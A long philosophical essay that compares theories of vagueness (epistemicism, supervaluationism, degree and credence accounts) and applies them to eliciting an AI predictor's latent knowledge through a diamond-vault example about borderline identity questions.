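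Still, the system might narrow the range. If it had good reason to think that one of these two rules was right, it would know the answer everywhere below 43% and above 50%, and the unknown stretch would shrink from 40 percentage points to about 7. Wright finds a gap in Williamson's argument here. The argument explains why nobody can know where the boundary is, but we also can't rule out many of the places where it isn't. Even if the exact boundary is unknowable, better knowledge might exclude some of these candidates. The appeal to shifting meanings explains why people can't exclude them now, but it doesn't obviously apply to a system that would detect the shifts.

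Such a system might be able to identify the rule by which use fixes meaning, choosing between candidates on grounds such as simplicity and fit with other theories. Williamson relies on similar grounds to defend classical logic, so it would be odd to dismiss them here without further argument. In a related objection that Domosławski discusses, Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin argue that if we are so unlikely to learn how use fixes meaning, we shouldn't be confident that it fixes a sharp boundary for every vague word.

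Adam Sennet raises a different objection to Williamson, using the example of an omniscient linguist named Barney. In Barney's community, people count as rich at $40,000 or more, and whenever someone's remark would move that boundary, Barney says something that cancels the effect. The boundary can no longer shift easily, yet Sennet argues that "rich" is still vague. If Sennet is right, shifting meanings can't be what makes a word vague, and Williamson needs another explanation of why the boundary is hidden.

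Williamson's doubt seems reasonable for people, and for systems that learn meanings only from people's answers, but it does not show that no system could know the answers to vague questions.

### What could fix so exact a line

Even people who accept the logic tend to ask how our careless use of a word could select one atom out of trillions. Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, discusses a version of this objection from John Burgess. The objection is that facts about meaning must hold because of more basic facts, roughly facts about how people use the words, and there don't seem to be enough of these to give "rich" a precise meaning.

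Domosławski replies with an analogy to a roulette wheel. The wheel's design explains why the ball always lands in exactly one slot, but explaining why it landed on 17 would take detailed physics. Similarly, bivalence explains why there is a boundary, and we can accept that there is one without being able to say why it falls at 52%. The analogy helps if one already accepts the argument for bivalence. But we can see the slots on a roulette wheel, whereas critics doubt that language has anything similar.

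Use might also leave several candidates exactly tied. Suppose we stipulate that every number above 15 is "nice" and every number below 13 is not, and say nothing about 13, 14 and 15. Williamson prefers to break the tie by treating falsity as the default, so if nothing makes it true that 14 is nice, it is false that 14 is nice. He can also let his opponents work out which sentences use makes true, accept their answer, and count all other simple sentences as false. Weatherson, following Burgess, calls this strategy "parasitic".

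On this strategy, if use makes "It's the same diamond" true only up to 30% replaced, the sentence is false beyond that point, so the boundary is at the bottom of the borderline region. A reporter that accepted this should answer "no" at 40%, where the even spread gave "yes" a credence of 0.75. An epistemicist can reply that the bottom of the region is itself hidden, since 30% was only a stipulation. That restores some uncertainty, but it doesn't support spreading credence evenly over the whole region.

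Weatherson shows that the strategy fails for vague names. It is vague which atoms belong to Kilimanjaro, so for each possible exact mass, our use of language doesn't make it true that Kilimanjaro has that mass. The strategy therefore counts every such sentence as false by default, but one of them must be true, because Kilimanjaro has some mass.

A better reply for epistemicists is that their rivals face a similar problem. Anyone who thinks a word has clear cases must explain how use makes the word apply to them and where they stop. If use can draw that line, it is less mysterious that it could draw the epistemicist's. The reply works best against theories on which the clear cases end sharply, and is weaker against those on which that boundary is also vague. Epistemicists also disagree somewhat about what they need to defend. Williamson and Sorensen accept sharp borderlines as a drawback of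 their view, but Jeffrey Watson argues in *Vagueness: Two Myths* that an epistemicist can keep bivalence without being committed to them.

### Whether it is really ignorance

The other main objection is that not knowing whether a half-replaced diamond is the same one doesn't feel like not knowing a fact. Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, contrasts it with cases in which science puts a fact out of reach, such as some details of the interior of a black hole. Field finds it "beyond belief" that whether Joe is rich is anything like that once we know all about Joe's finances. Field doesn't think this is just hostility to facts that nobody can check. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous but disagreed about whether there was a fact of the matter, and physicists took the disagreement to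 be real. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*, likewise note that physicists don't usually treat every inexactness they can't remove as ignorance.

Williamson can explain some of the difference. In the black hole case, the hidden fact concerns the object we are asking about. With Joe or the diamond, we may know all there is to know about the object, and the source of error is in our words. On Williamson's account, looking harder at the stone seems pointless because it is pointless. Wright also observes that two competent people can disagree about a borderline case without either having made a mistake in looking or reasoning. Wright grants that an epistemicist can accept this, though it might seem to count against epistemicism. The epistemicist can say that one of the two is wrong through bad luck, since ordinary methods of judging don't work so close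 to the boundary.

Some epistemicists go further and say that knowledge of a borderline case is conceptually impossible, whereas knowledge of the black hole is only physically impossible. Field argues that this doesn't help them. It is trivially impossible to know whether Joe is rich *given that he is a borderline case*, because every theory agrees that a borderline case rules out knowledge. It is also impossible to know *given that we have no way of finding out*, but that is equally true of the black hole. The epistemicist needs it to be conceptually impossible for anyone, whatever their abilities, to know whether someone with exactly Joe's finances is rich. Field sees no reason why it should be impossible if there is a fact about it, and our failure to detect the fact would be a "medical limitation on our part".

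Field intends this as a reason to reject epistemicism. An epistemicist can accept the conclusion and attribute the limitation to our insensitivity to small differences in meaning. But they then can't assume that every AI system shares it. A reporter's "I don't know" about the half-replaced diamond would apply only to that system, and a later system might have an answer to report.

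## Supervaluationism, on which a borderline question has no determinate answer

Supervaluationists think people's use of "the same diamond" settles the clear cases and leaves the others open, so there is no hidden fact about whether a stone with half its atoms replaced is the same diamond. Epistemicists, by contrast, think the phrase has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gave supervaluationism its standard form and describes vagueness, very roughly, as a deficiency of meaning.

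For example, the two rules for the artificial word "nice" leave the number 14 unclassified. Williamson would count 14 as not nice by default, but for Fine the word's meaning doesn't settle the question. Someone who wonders whether 14 is nice hasn't overlooked anything, because the two rules are all there is to know.

### Cut-offs from 30% to 70%

A *sharpening* is an admissible way of making a vague expression fully precise. To be admissible, according to *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (Roberts 2013), it must include every clear case, exclude every clear non-case, and never include one thing while excluding another that clearly fits the expression better.

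For the diamond, a sharpening is a cut-off. The stone counts as the same as long as the share of replaced atoms is no higher than the cut-off. To respect the stipulated clear cases, the cut-off must be at least 30% and less than 70%. If we use only whole percentages, there are 40 sharpenings.

A sentence is *supertrue* if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and *superfalse* if it is false on every one. Fine identifies truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity, so a sentence that is true on some sharpenings and false on others is neither true nor false. Adding the word "determinately" to the language lets speakers say so:

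- "Determinately A" is true if A is true on every admissible sharpening, and false otherwise.
- "It is indeterminate whether A" means that it is neither determinately the case that A nor determinately the case that not A.

Three of the 40 cut-offs are enough to show how this works. An "if" sentence here is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

| Sentence | Cut-off 35% | Cut-off 45% | Cut-off 55% | Overall |
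|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the same at 50% | False | False | True | Neither |
| It is not the same at 50% | True | True | False | Neither |
| It is the same or not the same at 50% | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| If it is the same at 50%, it is the same at 40% | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| If it is the same at 40%, it is the same at 50% | True | False | True | Neither |

This also gives an answer to the sorites. Every sharpening has a last stage at which the stone is the same, so the premise that "replacing one more atom never matters" is superfalse. Epistemicists also reject this premise, but on supervaluationism the last stage differs from one sharpening to the next, so there is no particular number of atoms for which "this is the last stage" is supertrue. Fine suspects that the premise is tempting partly because any particular number would look arbitrary, which need not involve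 vagueness. It is just as tempting to say that if some number of straws doesn't break a camel's back, one more won't either.

### Truths that connect borderline cases

"If it is the same at 50%, it is the same at 40%" is a *penumbral truth*, meaning that it holds because of how borderline cases relate to one another. However people classify the half-replaced stone, they can't call it the same without also calling a stone with fewer new atoms the same.

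Penumbral truths can also connect different words. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other, while "The blob is pink and small" is indeterminate. Kleene's three-valued logic gives both sentences the value ½, because it assigns "A and B" the lower of its parts' values and every part here has the value ½. Any other truth table would also give the two sentences the same value, because the inputs are identical. Supervaluationism gets both right, since a sharpening can make the blob pink and small but none can make it pink and red.

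List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, study why a sentence should have to be true on *every* sharpening, using a theory developed for courts and expert panels about how to combine several members' verdicts into one. Suppose we go with the majority instead, and there are three sharpenings. The stone is both original and flawless on the first, original but not flawless on the second, and flawless but not original on the third. It is then original on most sharpenings and flawless on most sharpenings, but on most it is not both, so a reporter that always gave the majority answer would contradict itself.

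List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent yes-or-no verdicts.
- Whatever follows from overall truths is also an overall truth.
- If the sharpenings agree about everything, the overall verdict agrees with them.
- Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on what the sharpenings say about that sentence.
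- Every sharpening can make a difference in some circumstances.

If we require every sentence to be true or false, no rule meets all the conditions. If we then allow some sharpenings to be irrelevant, the only rules that meet the other conditions are those on which a single sharpening determines whether each sentence is true or false. Epistemicism has this structure, since it holds that one cut-off is correct although nobody knows which.

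Anyone who rejects supervaluationism must also reject at least one of the theorem's conditions. Some philosophers willingly reject the fourth, because they want the truth of a compound sentence to depend on the truth of its parts, as it does in Kleene's logic.

Another option is subvaluationism, on which a sentence is true if at least one sharpening makes it true. "This is our diamond" and "This isn't our diamond" are then both true of the half-replaced stone. This would be a poor convention for a reporter that gives one-word answers. With whole-percentage cut-offs, "yes" would be true of any stone up to 69% replaced. Under supervaluationism, "yes" is true only up to 30%, so the overseer learns much more from it.

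### What is left to elicit

A direct translator has no true yes-or-no answer to give about the half-replaced stone, but it can still report other things:

- The underlying facts, such as how many atoms are new, when the replacement happened and who did it.
- The fact that the case is borderline.
- Penumbral truths about how the case relates to others.

For Fine, whether a vague sentence is indefinite is as much a matter of fact as whether a precise one is true. If the borderline cases of "bald" were exactly the people with 40 to 60 hairs, "It is indefinite whether Herbert is bald" would mean that Herbert has between 40 and 60 hairs. Likewise, the overseer learns from "It is indeterminate whether this is our diamond" that the share of new atoms falls within a certain range.

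Some penumbral truths reveal nothing about the vault. Anyone who understands English can see that if a stone with 50% of its atoms replaced is still the original, so is one with 40% replaced, and a human simulator would get this right too. Other penumbral truths depend on hidden facts about the vault. Suppose it holds two stones that look untouched, but 55% of the atoms in the left one are new, compared with 45% in the right one. "If the left stone is still the original, so is the right one" is determinately true. The converse is indeterminate, because a cut-off of 50% makes it false. A human simulator that takes both stones for untouched would affirm both sentences. A direct translator would affirm only the first, so the overseer would learn which stone has the better claim to be an original, even if neither determinately is one.

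A reporter could also give a number. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams 2010) defines the degree to which a claim is determinate as the share of sharpenings that make it true. At *x*% replaced, for whole percentages in the borderline range, this is (70 − *x*) / 40, or 0.75 at 40%. An epistemicist who spreads credence evenly gets the same figure, but here it measures how usage leaves the matter and does not imply that anyone is ignorant of anything. Counting works for 40 sharpenings, but if there are infinitely many, someone has to decide how to weight them, and Williams is agnostic about whether any way of doing so is privileged. The figure also leaves open whether anyone should be 75% confident that the stone is the same.

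Much of this seems to fall within the narrow version of the elicitation problem. In the sample training code that Christiano and colleagues provide, people ask questions that they think have unambiguous answers. "Which stone has more new atoms?" and "If the left one is original, is the right one?" both qualify. So does "Is this a borderline case?" when the stone is well inside the borderline region. Leaving out ambiguous questions therefore excludes fewer questions about the half-replaced stone than it might appear to.

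Overseers can also settle the headline question themselves. Suppose the vault's insurer decides that a stone counts as the original as long as no more than 40% of its atoms are new. Fine would say that this extends the meaning of the words without changing it, because the new rule is an admissible sharpening. Everything that was already true stays true, so the vault's earlier records would need no correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats such a rule as a departure from literal usage. On either account, the reporter can answer "no" at 50%, provided the answer specifies the rule.

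### Borderline cases of "borderline"

Real words don't have cutoffs as precise as the stipulated 30% and 70%. *Higher-order vagueness* is vagueness about which sharpenings are admissible, and it means that "borderline" and "indeterminate" have borderline cases too.

Suppose two accounts of the admissible cut-offs fit our usage equally well, one running from 30% to 70% and the other from 35% to 65%. A stone at 50% is borderline on both. A stone at 32% is borderline on the first but clearly the same on the second, so it is indeterminate whether it is indeterminate. A reporter that flatly answered "indeterminate" at 32% would be claiming more precision than the words have.

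The simple definition of "determinately" can't express this. With one fixed set of sharpenings, every sentence either is or isn't true on all of them, so "determinately A" never has borderline cases. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* notes that on this definition "definitely A" implies "definitely definitely A". Fine responds by letting the set of admissible sharpenings vary as well, then the set of admissible sets, and so on, so that "determinately A" no longer guarantees "determinately determinately A". There seems to be no natural place to stop, though Fine admits that our intuitions seem to give out after the second or third order.

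Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, arguing that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that people avoid repeating "borderline" because it gets confusing, as repeating "million" does. A reporter can mostly avoid the dispute. It can call the stone borderline when 50% of its atoms are new, and near the edges of the borderline range it can give the share of new atoms and say that the description is doubtful.

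Fine's own later work poses a more serious challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2020 Fine denied that any case is borderline in itself. Someone who goes through the whole series of stones must suspend judgement somewhere, but not at any particular stone. Fine still thinks we can't deny "it is the same or it isn't" about any one stone, but now rejects the conjunction of all such sentences along the series. If that is right, "This stone is borderline" makes sense only relative to a range of cases, and a reporter should describe the series along with the stone. Williamson objects that the resulting logic rules out even more innocent inferences than intuitionism, an older rival to classical logic, does.

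### A true "or" with nothing true on either side

People usually object first that "It is the same or it is not the same" can't be true if neither part is true. Fine replies that the objection uses "true" in two ways. On any one sharpening, a true "or" sentence has a true part. Here, which part is true varies between sharpenings, so neither is true on all of them.

Ambiguity works similarly. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish, and someone says, "John went to the bank or he didn't." This is true whichever kind of bank they mean, but "John went to the bank" is true on only one reading. Michael Tye objects that we normally settle what a sentence means before applying logic to it, so a sentence that would be true however we disambiguated it need not be true before we do. The objection has some force, but Tye's opponents can reply that "It is pink and red", said of the blob, seems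 false even before anyone has made either word precise.

Claims that something exists raise the same problem. "There was an exact stage at which this stopped being our diamond" is supertrue, and an overseer who heard it would reasonably ask which stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry about whether it is honest to say such things and then add that there isn't really a sharp threshold. But a reporter needs to add this, because otherwise the overseer would search the logs for a stage that nobody could identify.

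### Supertruth as one sense of "true"

According to *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore also complain that supervaluationists violate core principles about truth. Ordinarily, "This is our diamond" is true if and only if this is our diamond. Roberts shows why supervaluationists must give up that principle if truth is supertruth. Either this is our diamond or it isn't, so if the principle held for both "This is our diamond" and "This isn't our diamond", one of them would be true. But neither is true of the half-replaced stone.

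Reasoning by cases also breaks down. Suppose an overseer argues as follows:

1. If this is our diamond, it is determinately our diamond.
2. If it isn't our diamond, it is determinately not our diamond.
3. Either it is or it isn't.
4. So the question has a determinate answer.

Whenever "This is our diamond" is supertrue, so is "This is determinately our diamond", which seems to support the first step. The second step seems right for the same reason, and the third is supertrue, but the conclusion is false at 50%.

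Varzi (2007) recommends testing an argument's validity by whether it preserves truth on each sharpening separately, rather than whether it preserves supertruth. At a cut-off of 55%, the half-replaced stone is our diamond but isn't *determinately* our diamond, so the overseer's first step fails and reasoning by cases is safe. Williamson thinks this test is awkward for anyone who identifies truth with supertruth, because valid arguments are supposed to preserve truth.

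Roberts responds by no longer identifying truth with supertruth. On this rival version, a supertrue sentence is true, but a sentence can be true without being supertrue. "This is our diamond" is then either true or false at 50%, and the ordinary principle about truth holds, but there is no fact of the matter about which. Field (1998), in *LEM and determinate truth value*, holds much the same view. He says of determinate truth what supervaluationists say of truth, and suspects that the difference is only notational. Fine already allowed for two senses of "true", one that obeys the ordinary principle and a stronger one that means "determinately true" in the first sense.

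Williamson argued that this version collapses into epistemicism. Once a sentence can be true without being supertrue, "borderline" loses its connection with truth, and Williamson thought borderline cases could then be explained only as cases that competent speakers can't know about. Roberts replies that a case is borderline when usage and the world fail to settle it, and compares vague language to a game in which players make up their favourite US president as they go along. If a player says only that their favourite served in the twentieth century, the rules make it correct to say that this president was a Democrat or a Republican, but they don't make it correct to name either party. An epistemicist thinks that usage and the world pick out one boundary for "the same diamond", in a way we can't trace, while Roberts thinks they pick out only a range.

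That is a real difference, since someone who knew everything about how words get their meanings would find a boundary on one view and only a range on the other. But Roberts must also accept that one of two opposed sentences is true although nothing makes it so, which some people will find as hard to believe as a hidden boundary. Overseers don't need to choose between the two versions, because if they ask whether this is *determinately* the diamond they put in, the answer at 50% is "no" on both.

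### False reports and unlucky guesses

On the standard version of supervaluationism, a bare "yes" about the half-replaced stone is neither true nor false. But Fine also says that to assert something is to assert that it is definitely so, and "This is definitely our diamond" is false. A reporter that answers "yes" therefore wrongly presents an open question as settled.

Other reports are false in a more ordinary way, such as "yes" at 80% replaced or "indeterminate" at 10%. Two answers can also be false together when neither is false alone. If a reporter says "no" when 40% of the atoms are new and "yes" when 50% are, no sharpening makes both answers true. A reporter that answered borderline questions at random would eventually do this. If the overseers knew that the proportion of new atoms never fell, they could catch such a reporter by asking every month and looking for a "no" followed by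 a "yes". They wouldn't catch a reporter that consistently used its own cut-off, such as 52%.

For an epistemicist, the reporter with the 52% cut-off is guessing. Its "yes" at 50% is true if the real boundary is at 55% and false if it is at 45%, and someone who learned where the boundary was could correct it. For a supervaluationist, there is no determinate boundary for the reporter to be right or wrong about. Further study of the stone or of English couldn't show that "yes" is right, though people could make it right by agreeing to use the words more precisely.

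## What a fully informed mind would believe about a borderline case

Philosophers who agree that a borderline question has no determinate answer disagree about what a well-informed person should believe about it. This matters for latent-knowledge elicitation because its aim is to find out what the predictor believes. Suppose the predictor knows how many atoms in the diamond are new, how people use the words, and every other precise fact that might be relevant. What credence should it have in "This is our diamond" and in "This isn't our diamond"?

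On the usual theory of credence, a mind's credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. If it loses confidence in one, it has to gain confidence in the other, so it can't have low confidence in both.

### Credences that add up to less than 1

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field drops the requirement that credences in a question's two answers add up to 1. He proposes that to regard a question as indeterminate is to have credences that add up to less than 1. The larger the shortfall, the more strongly someone regards the question as indeterminate.

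Field builds these credences from an ordinary probability function P, which also covers sentences containing "determinately":

credence in A = P(determinately A)

P is only a formal device, and Field doesn't suggest that anyone has it in their head. Suppose an overseer who can't see the atoms gives a 20% chance to the stone's being determinately the original, 30% to its being determinately not the original, and 50% to its being borderline. The overseer's credences in "yes" and "no" are then 0.2 and 0.3, which fall short of 1 by 0.5. The predictor is certain that the stone is borderline, so its credence in each answer is 0. Its credence in "It is our diamond or it isn't" is still 1, because that sentence is determinately true.

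The proposal is meant to explain why it seems misguided even to speculate about whether Joe, a borderline case, is rich. Someone with a credence of 0.5 could bet on the answer and sensibly wonder whether they had won, but someone with no credence in either answer has nothing to wonder about.

The scheme also handles borderline cases of "borderline", such as the stone with 32% of its atoms replaced. A predictor that is certain the stone is such a case has credence 0 in both "It is determinately our diamond" and "It is not determinately our diamond".

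In *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, Dietz doubts that these numbers can naturally be read as degrees of belief. It seems possible to have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads on the next flip, 0.5 that the coin is green, and 0.5 in the negation of each claim, while being sure that only the first claim has a definite answer. Field's account rules this out, because on that account someone's credences in a claim and its negation fix how indeterminate they take the claim to be. Anyone who shares Dietz's intuition will want credence in indeterminacy to be a separate number.

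Credences in a claim and its negation can also sum to less than 1 without any vagueness. Field's credences obey laws that Glenn Shafer developed for other purposes. In Shafer's system, someone with no evidence about what is in a sealed box can have credence 0 in "There is a diamond inside" and credence 0 in its negation. A reporter that output two zeros would therefore still have to indicate whether they came from vagueness or from a lack of evidence.

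Field later changed position on the logic. In *No fact of the matter* (2003), Field argues that we can make sense of indeterminate questions only by rejecting the law of excluded middle. This removes an oddity in the earlier account, which held that one of the two answers holds but that it is misguided to wonder which. Rejecting the law has to mean refusing to accept "It is or isn't our diamond" and not accepting its negation either, because the negation leads to a contradiction in most logics. As Williams describes Field's later view, someone who believes that a claim is indeterminate must reject both the claim and its negation. A reporter limited to "yes" and "no" couldn't express that attitude.

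### Half-belief

Stephen Schiffer thinks that people considering Harry, who is borderline bald, feel some pull towards calling him bald and some pull towards denying it. He calls this state *vagueness-related partial belief* and distinguishes it from *standard partial belief*, the ordinary uncertainty someone has about how an unseen coin landed.

The two kinds of partial belief follow different rules. MacFarlane illustrates this with two coins in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, his review of Schiffer's *The Things We Mean* (2003). If you are about to flip both coins, you should have a credence of 0.25 that the first will land heads and the second tails. Now suppose the first coin is borderline shiny, the second is borderline old, and you half-believe each description. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old. For partial beliefs about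 borderline cases, Schiffer sets the degree of belief in "A and B" at the lower of the degrees for A and B, instead of multiplying them.

One mind can have both kinds of belief about the same question. Suppose a predictor thinks it equally likely that 20% or 50% of the atoms are new, and that the diamond is clearly ours at 20% but a borderline case at 50%. Its standard belief in "This is our diamond" is 0.5, the probability of the clear case. The remaining 0.5 is the probability of the borderline case, and it splits evenly into vagueness-related beliefs of 0.25 in "yes" and 0.25 in "no".

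Schiffer requires a person's standard and vagueness-related degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation to add up to 1. MacFarlane shows that Schiffer's rules can break this requirement. If you have 0.3 of each kind of belief in each of two independent claims, and 0.2 of each kind in each negation, the four numbers for each claim add up to 1. But for "both claims are true", the rules give 0.09 standard belief for and 0.36 against, and 0.3 vagueness-related belief for and 0.2 against, which add up to only 0.95. MacFarlane finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling but thinks Schiffer has only hinted at the rules that would define them.

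Nicholas Smith uses only one kind of partial belief. He thinks truth comes in degrees, and that a mind's credence in a sentence should equal the degree of truth it expects the sentence to have. If "This is our diamond" is half true when half the atoms are new, a fully informed predictor should believe it to degree 0.5. MacFarlane points out that degrees of truth can also explain the ambivalence Schiffer describes. When a sentence is half true, calling it true is exactly as correct as calling it false, so people would feel pulled both ways.

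Both accounts have trouble with comparisons. Suppose the right-hand stone is the original to degree 0.5 and the left-hand stone, which has a few more new atoms, is the original to degree 0.4 (I adapted this from Rosanna Keefe's example about two men's heights). If a conjunction takes the lower degree of its two parts, "Both stones are originals" gets 0.4. But "The left one is an original and the right one isn't" also gets 0.4, although no cut-off could make it true.

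Williams describes how to avoid this by matching credence to the share of sharpenings that make a sentence true. The half-replaced stone still gets 0.5, but the absurd claim about the two stones gets 0.

### Silence without ignorance

*Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr 2003) examines why people avoid answering questions about borderline cases. Suppose you can see just well enough to tell that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, and someone who can't see it asks whether it is at least 65% full. The right answer is "I don't know". But if they ask whether it is *pretty* full, "I don't know" would mislead them into thinking that you can't see the glass very well. "Yes" would make them expect a fuller glass, and "no" an emptier one, so you would avoid both answers even if you could see the glass better.

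Dorr imagines how such a practice could begin, with two fruit-gatherers who can make only two sounds. A hoot leads the hearer to expect a tree with more fruit, and a yelp leads the hearer to expect one with less. At first the hearer can't see when the other has found a tree, so the finder has to choose a sound even for a middling one. Once the hearer can see when a tree has been found, the finder can stay silent about middling trees to avoid misleading the hearer. The hearer comes to expect this, and silence becomes a sign of a middling tree. The finder may know that there are exactly 65 fruit and still have good reason to stay silent.

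Most philosophers would add that nobody can know the answer to an indeterminate question. Dorr argues that this is inconsistent with saying that nobody is ignorant of the answer. You are ignorant of something only if it is true and you don't know it. Suppose the predictor doesn't know that this is our diamond and doesn't know that it isn't. If the predictor also isn't ignorant of anything, then this isn't our diamond, since otherwise the predictor would be ignorant of that fact. By the same reasoning, it isn't the case that this isn't our diamond, which contradicts the first conclusion.

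Dorr concludes that it can be indeterminate whether someone knows the answer, and even whether they believe it. If someone asked "Do you think the glass is pretty full?", Dorr would be inclined to say "Sort of" or "I do and I don't". In the vault case, "Does the predictor believe that this is our diamond?" may be as indeterminate as the question about the diamond. Researchers who examined the predictor's internal state and found no clear belief either way might not have missed anything.

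David Barnett doubts that there is any indeterminacy to have an attitude towards. *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* (2003) supposes that it is unsettled whether Jud is bald. Then it isn't true that Jud is bald, and it isn't true that he is not bald. But Jud is bald only if it is true that he is, so he is not bald, and by the same reasoning he is not *not* bald. This contradiction leads Barnett to look for an explanation of vagueness without indeterminacy. Barnett has also offered cases in which someone supposedly knows the answer to a vague question. One reply is that competent speakers are ambivalent about vague questions when they consider them, and that nobody knows something they are ambivalent about. That is plausible for people, but a predictor might not share their ambivalence.

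### A decision still to make

MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, argues that ambivalence about a borderline case is indecision about where to draw a line. His evidence is how people talk. If we know Miguel's exact height and he is borderline tall, "Miguel is probably tall" sounds odd, but "We should probably count Miguel as tall" sounds fine. If we are judging by eye whether Miguel is taller than a pole, "Miguel is probably taller than that pole" sounds fine, but talk of counting him as taller would be odd. An epistemicist could reply that people talk this way because they don't believe in hidden boundaries, and that they are mistaken.

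On MacFarlane's account, someone who calls a thing "tall" expresses a belief about the world combined with a plan for using the word. The same goes for "the same diamond", so what a reporter's "yes" does depends on what the overseers have already settled:

- If they know that half the atoms are new, "yes" is a proposal to put the cut-off at 50% or higher.
- If they have agreed on a cut-off of 40%, "yes" tells them that at most 40% of the atoms are new.
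- If they have settled neither, "yes" ties the two together, so that learning the share of new atoms would also limit where they could put the cut-off.

A predictor can know everything about the vault without having a plan for how to apply the words used to describe it. If the reporter still says "yes" at 50%, it has in effect chosen a cut-off for the overseers, who may mistake that choice for something it discovered about the vault.

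MacFarlane also distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. Someone who can't decide between two brands of toothpaste still has a choice to make, while someone who has concluded that either will do has finished deliberating. Likewise, overseers need a rule about the diamond if they are undecided, but not if they are indifferent.

### No required attitude

Williams (2012), in *Indeterminacy and normative silence*, tries to explain why philosophers can't agree on the proper reaction to borderline cases, and why different kinds of indeterminacy prompt such different reactions. Truth normally guides belief, since we should believe what is true and reject what is false. Williams suggests that when a question is indeterminate, this guidance runs out. No particular attitude is then required, so two fully informed minds could react differently without either making a mistake. (How they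 should act is a further problem, which Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, takes up.)

Matti Eklund replies that Williams's proposal may be the familiar view that "indeterminacy" covers several different phenomena, a view Williams wanted to reject, or it may be something more radical that his arguments don't support well enough. If the radical version is right, a reporter could still describe the predictor's attitude accurately, but trainers would have no grounds for marking the attitude itself right or wrong.

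### Reading a report of 0.5

The table gives each account's prediction for a mind that knows that exactly half the atoms are new. Where an account includes a cut-off, the table uses whole percentages from 30% to 70%.

| Account | "It is our diamond" | "It isn't" | "It is or it isn't" | Is there a belief to elicit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism, boundary unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes, a partial belief that reflects ignorance of the boundary |
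| Field, 2000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not in either answer |
| Field, 2003 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Not in either answer |
| Schiffer | 0.5 (vagueness-related) | 0.5 (vagueness-related) | 0.5 (vagueness-related) | Yes, of a special kind |
| Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, a partial belief |
| Share of sharpenings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes, a partial belief |
| Dorr | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Accept | Indeterminate |
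| MacFarlane | Undecided | Undecided | Accept, unless plans can be indifferent | No, only a decision to make |
| Williams, 2012 | Nothing required | Nothing required | Not specified | Only whatever attitude the mind happens to have |

A bare report of 0.5 could therefore mean that the reporter doesn't know where a hidden boundary lies, that the sentence is half true, or that the reporter feels pulled both ways. Asking about a combination of claims helps a little to tell these apart. Suppose the diamond sits on a cushion that is borderline old, and the reporter also gives 0.5 to "The cushion is old". If it then gives 0.5 to "This is our diamond and the cushion is old", it seems to be following Schiffer's or Smith's rules. If it gives 0.25, it may be ignorant of two unrelated boundaries, or it may be ignorant of nothing and be counting sharpenings, since a quarter of the possible pairs of cut-offs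 make both claims true.

The reporter would be more useful if it gave the probabilities that the stone is determinately the original, determinately not the original, and borderline. For the predictor that can't tell whether 20% or 50% of the atoms are new, these would be 0.5, 0 and 0.5. On Field's earlier account, they give credences of 0.5 in "yes" and 0 in "no". On Smith's account, the credence in "yes" is 0.75, as it is for an epistemicist who spreads credence evenly. The overseers could use the report without first choosing a theory of vagueness.

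### Asking someone who knows everything

Suppose an omniscient and cooperative speaker watches the diamond being replaced atom by atom, and after each step we ask, "Is this the diamond we put in?" An ordinary person would answer "yes" at first and stop at some point, perhaps a different one each time. Williamson argued that omniscient speakers would all stop at the same step if they were cooperative and equally conservative in using any discretion the words gave them. *God's silence* (Paganini 2010) retells the experiment with a row of women whose heights decrease from 2 metres to 1 metre.

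Dorr gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose we tell each speaker to say "yes" if and only if the thing in front of them is a heap. If they all obey, each says "yes" exactly when the others do.

If all such speakers stopped at the same step, full knowledge would settle where to stop, and a good enough reporter might tell us. But the step they agreed on needn't be the point where the stone stops being our diamond. Speakers who say "yes" only when the words require it would stop after the last clear case, at about 30%. Their agreement would then show that the clear cases have a sharp boundary. That would still be a problem for supervaluationists, who usually want that boundary to be vague too.

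If the speakers stopped at different steps, full knowledge would not determine where to stop. Overseers would then learn something about a reporter from the step at which it stopped, but very little about the diamond. On MacFarlane's account, the speakers would have made different decisions. He compares answering a series of such questions to planning a child's party. If you have agreed to buy at least 15 balloons, you have no obvious reason to refuse to buy at least 16, but you have to refuse at some point or you will end up with far too many.

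Dorr doubts that the speakers have to agree. When something is a borderline heap, it is indeterminate whether a speaker who says "yes" has obeyed the instruction, and also whether one who stays silent has. Since neither response definitely obeys, there is no reason to expect every cooperative speaker to choose the same one. We could restore Williamson's conclusion by defining a "cooperative" speaker as one who acts only on the desire to say "yes" exactly when the thing is a heap, but it would then be indeterminate which speakers were cooperative.

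Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, considers what a supervaluationist should expect an omniscient speaker to say. According to Paganini, Hawthorne answers that the speaker's "yes" would change gradually, until the speaker was definitely no longer saying it. The speaker's behaviour would have no sharp boundary because the series has none.

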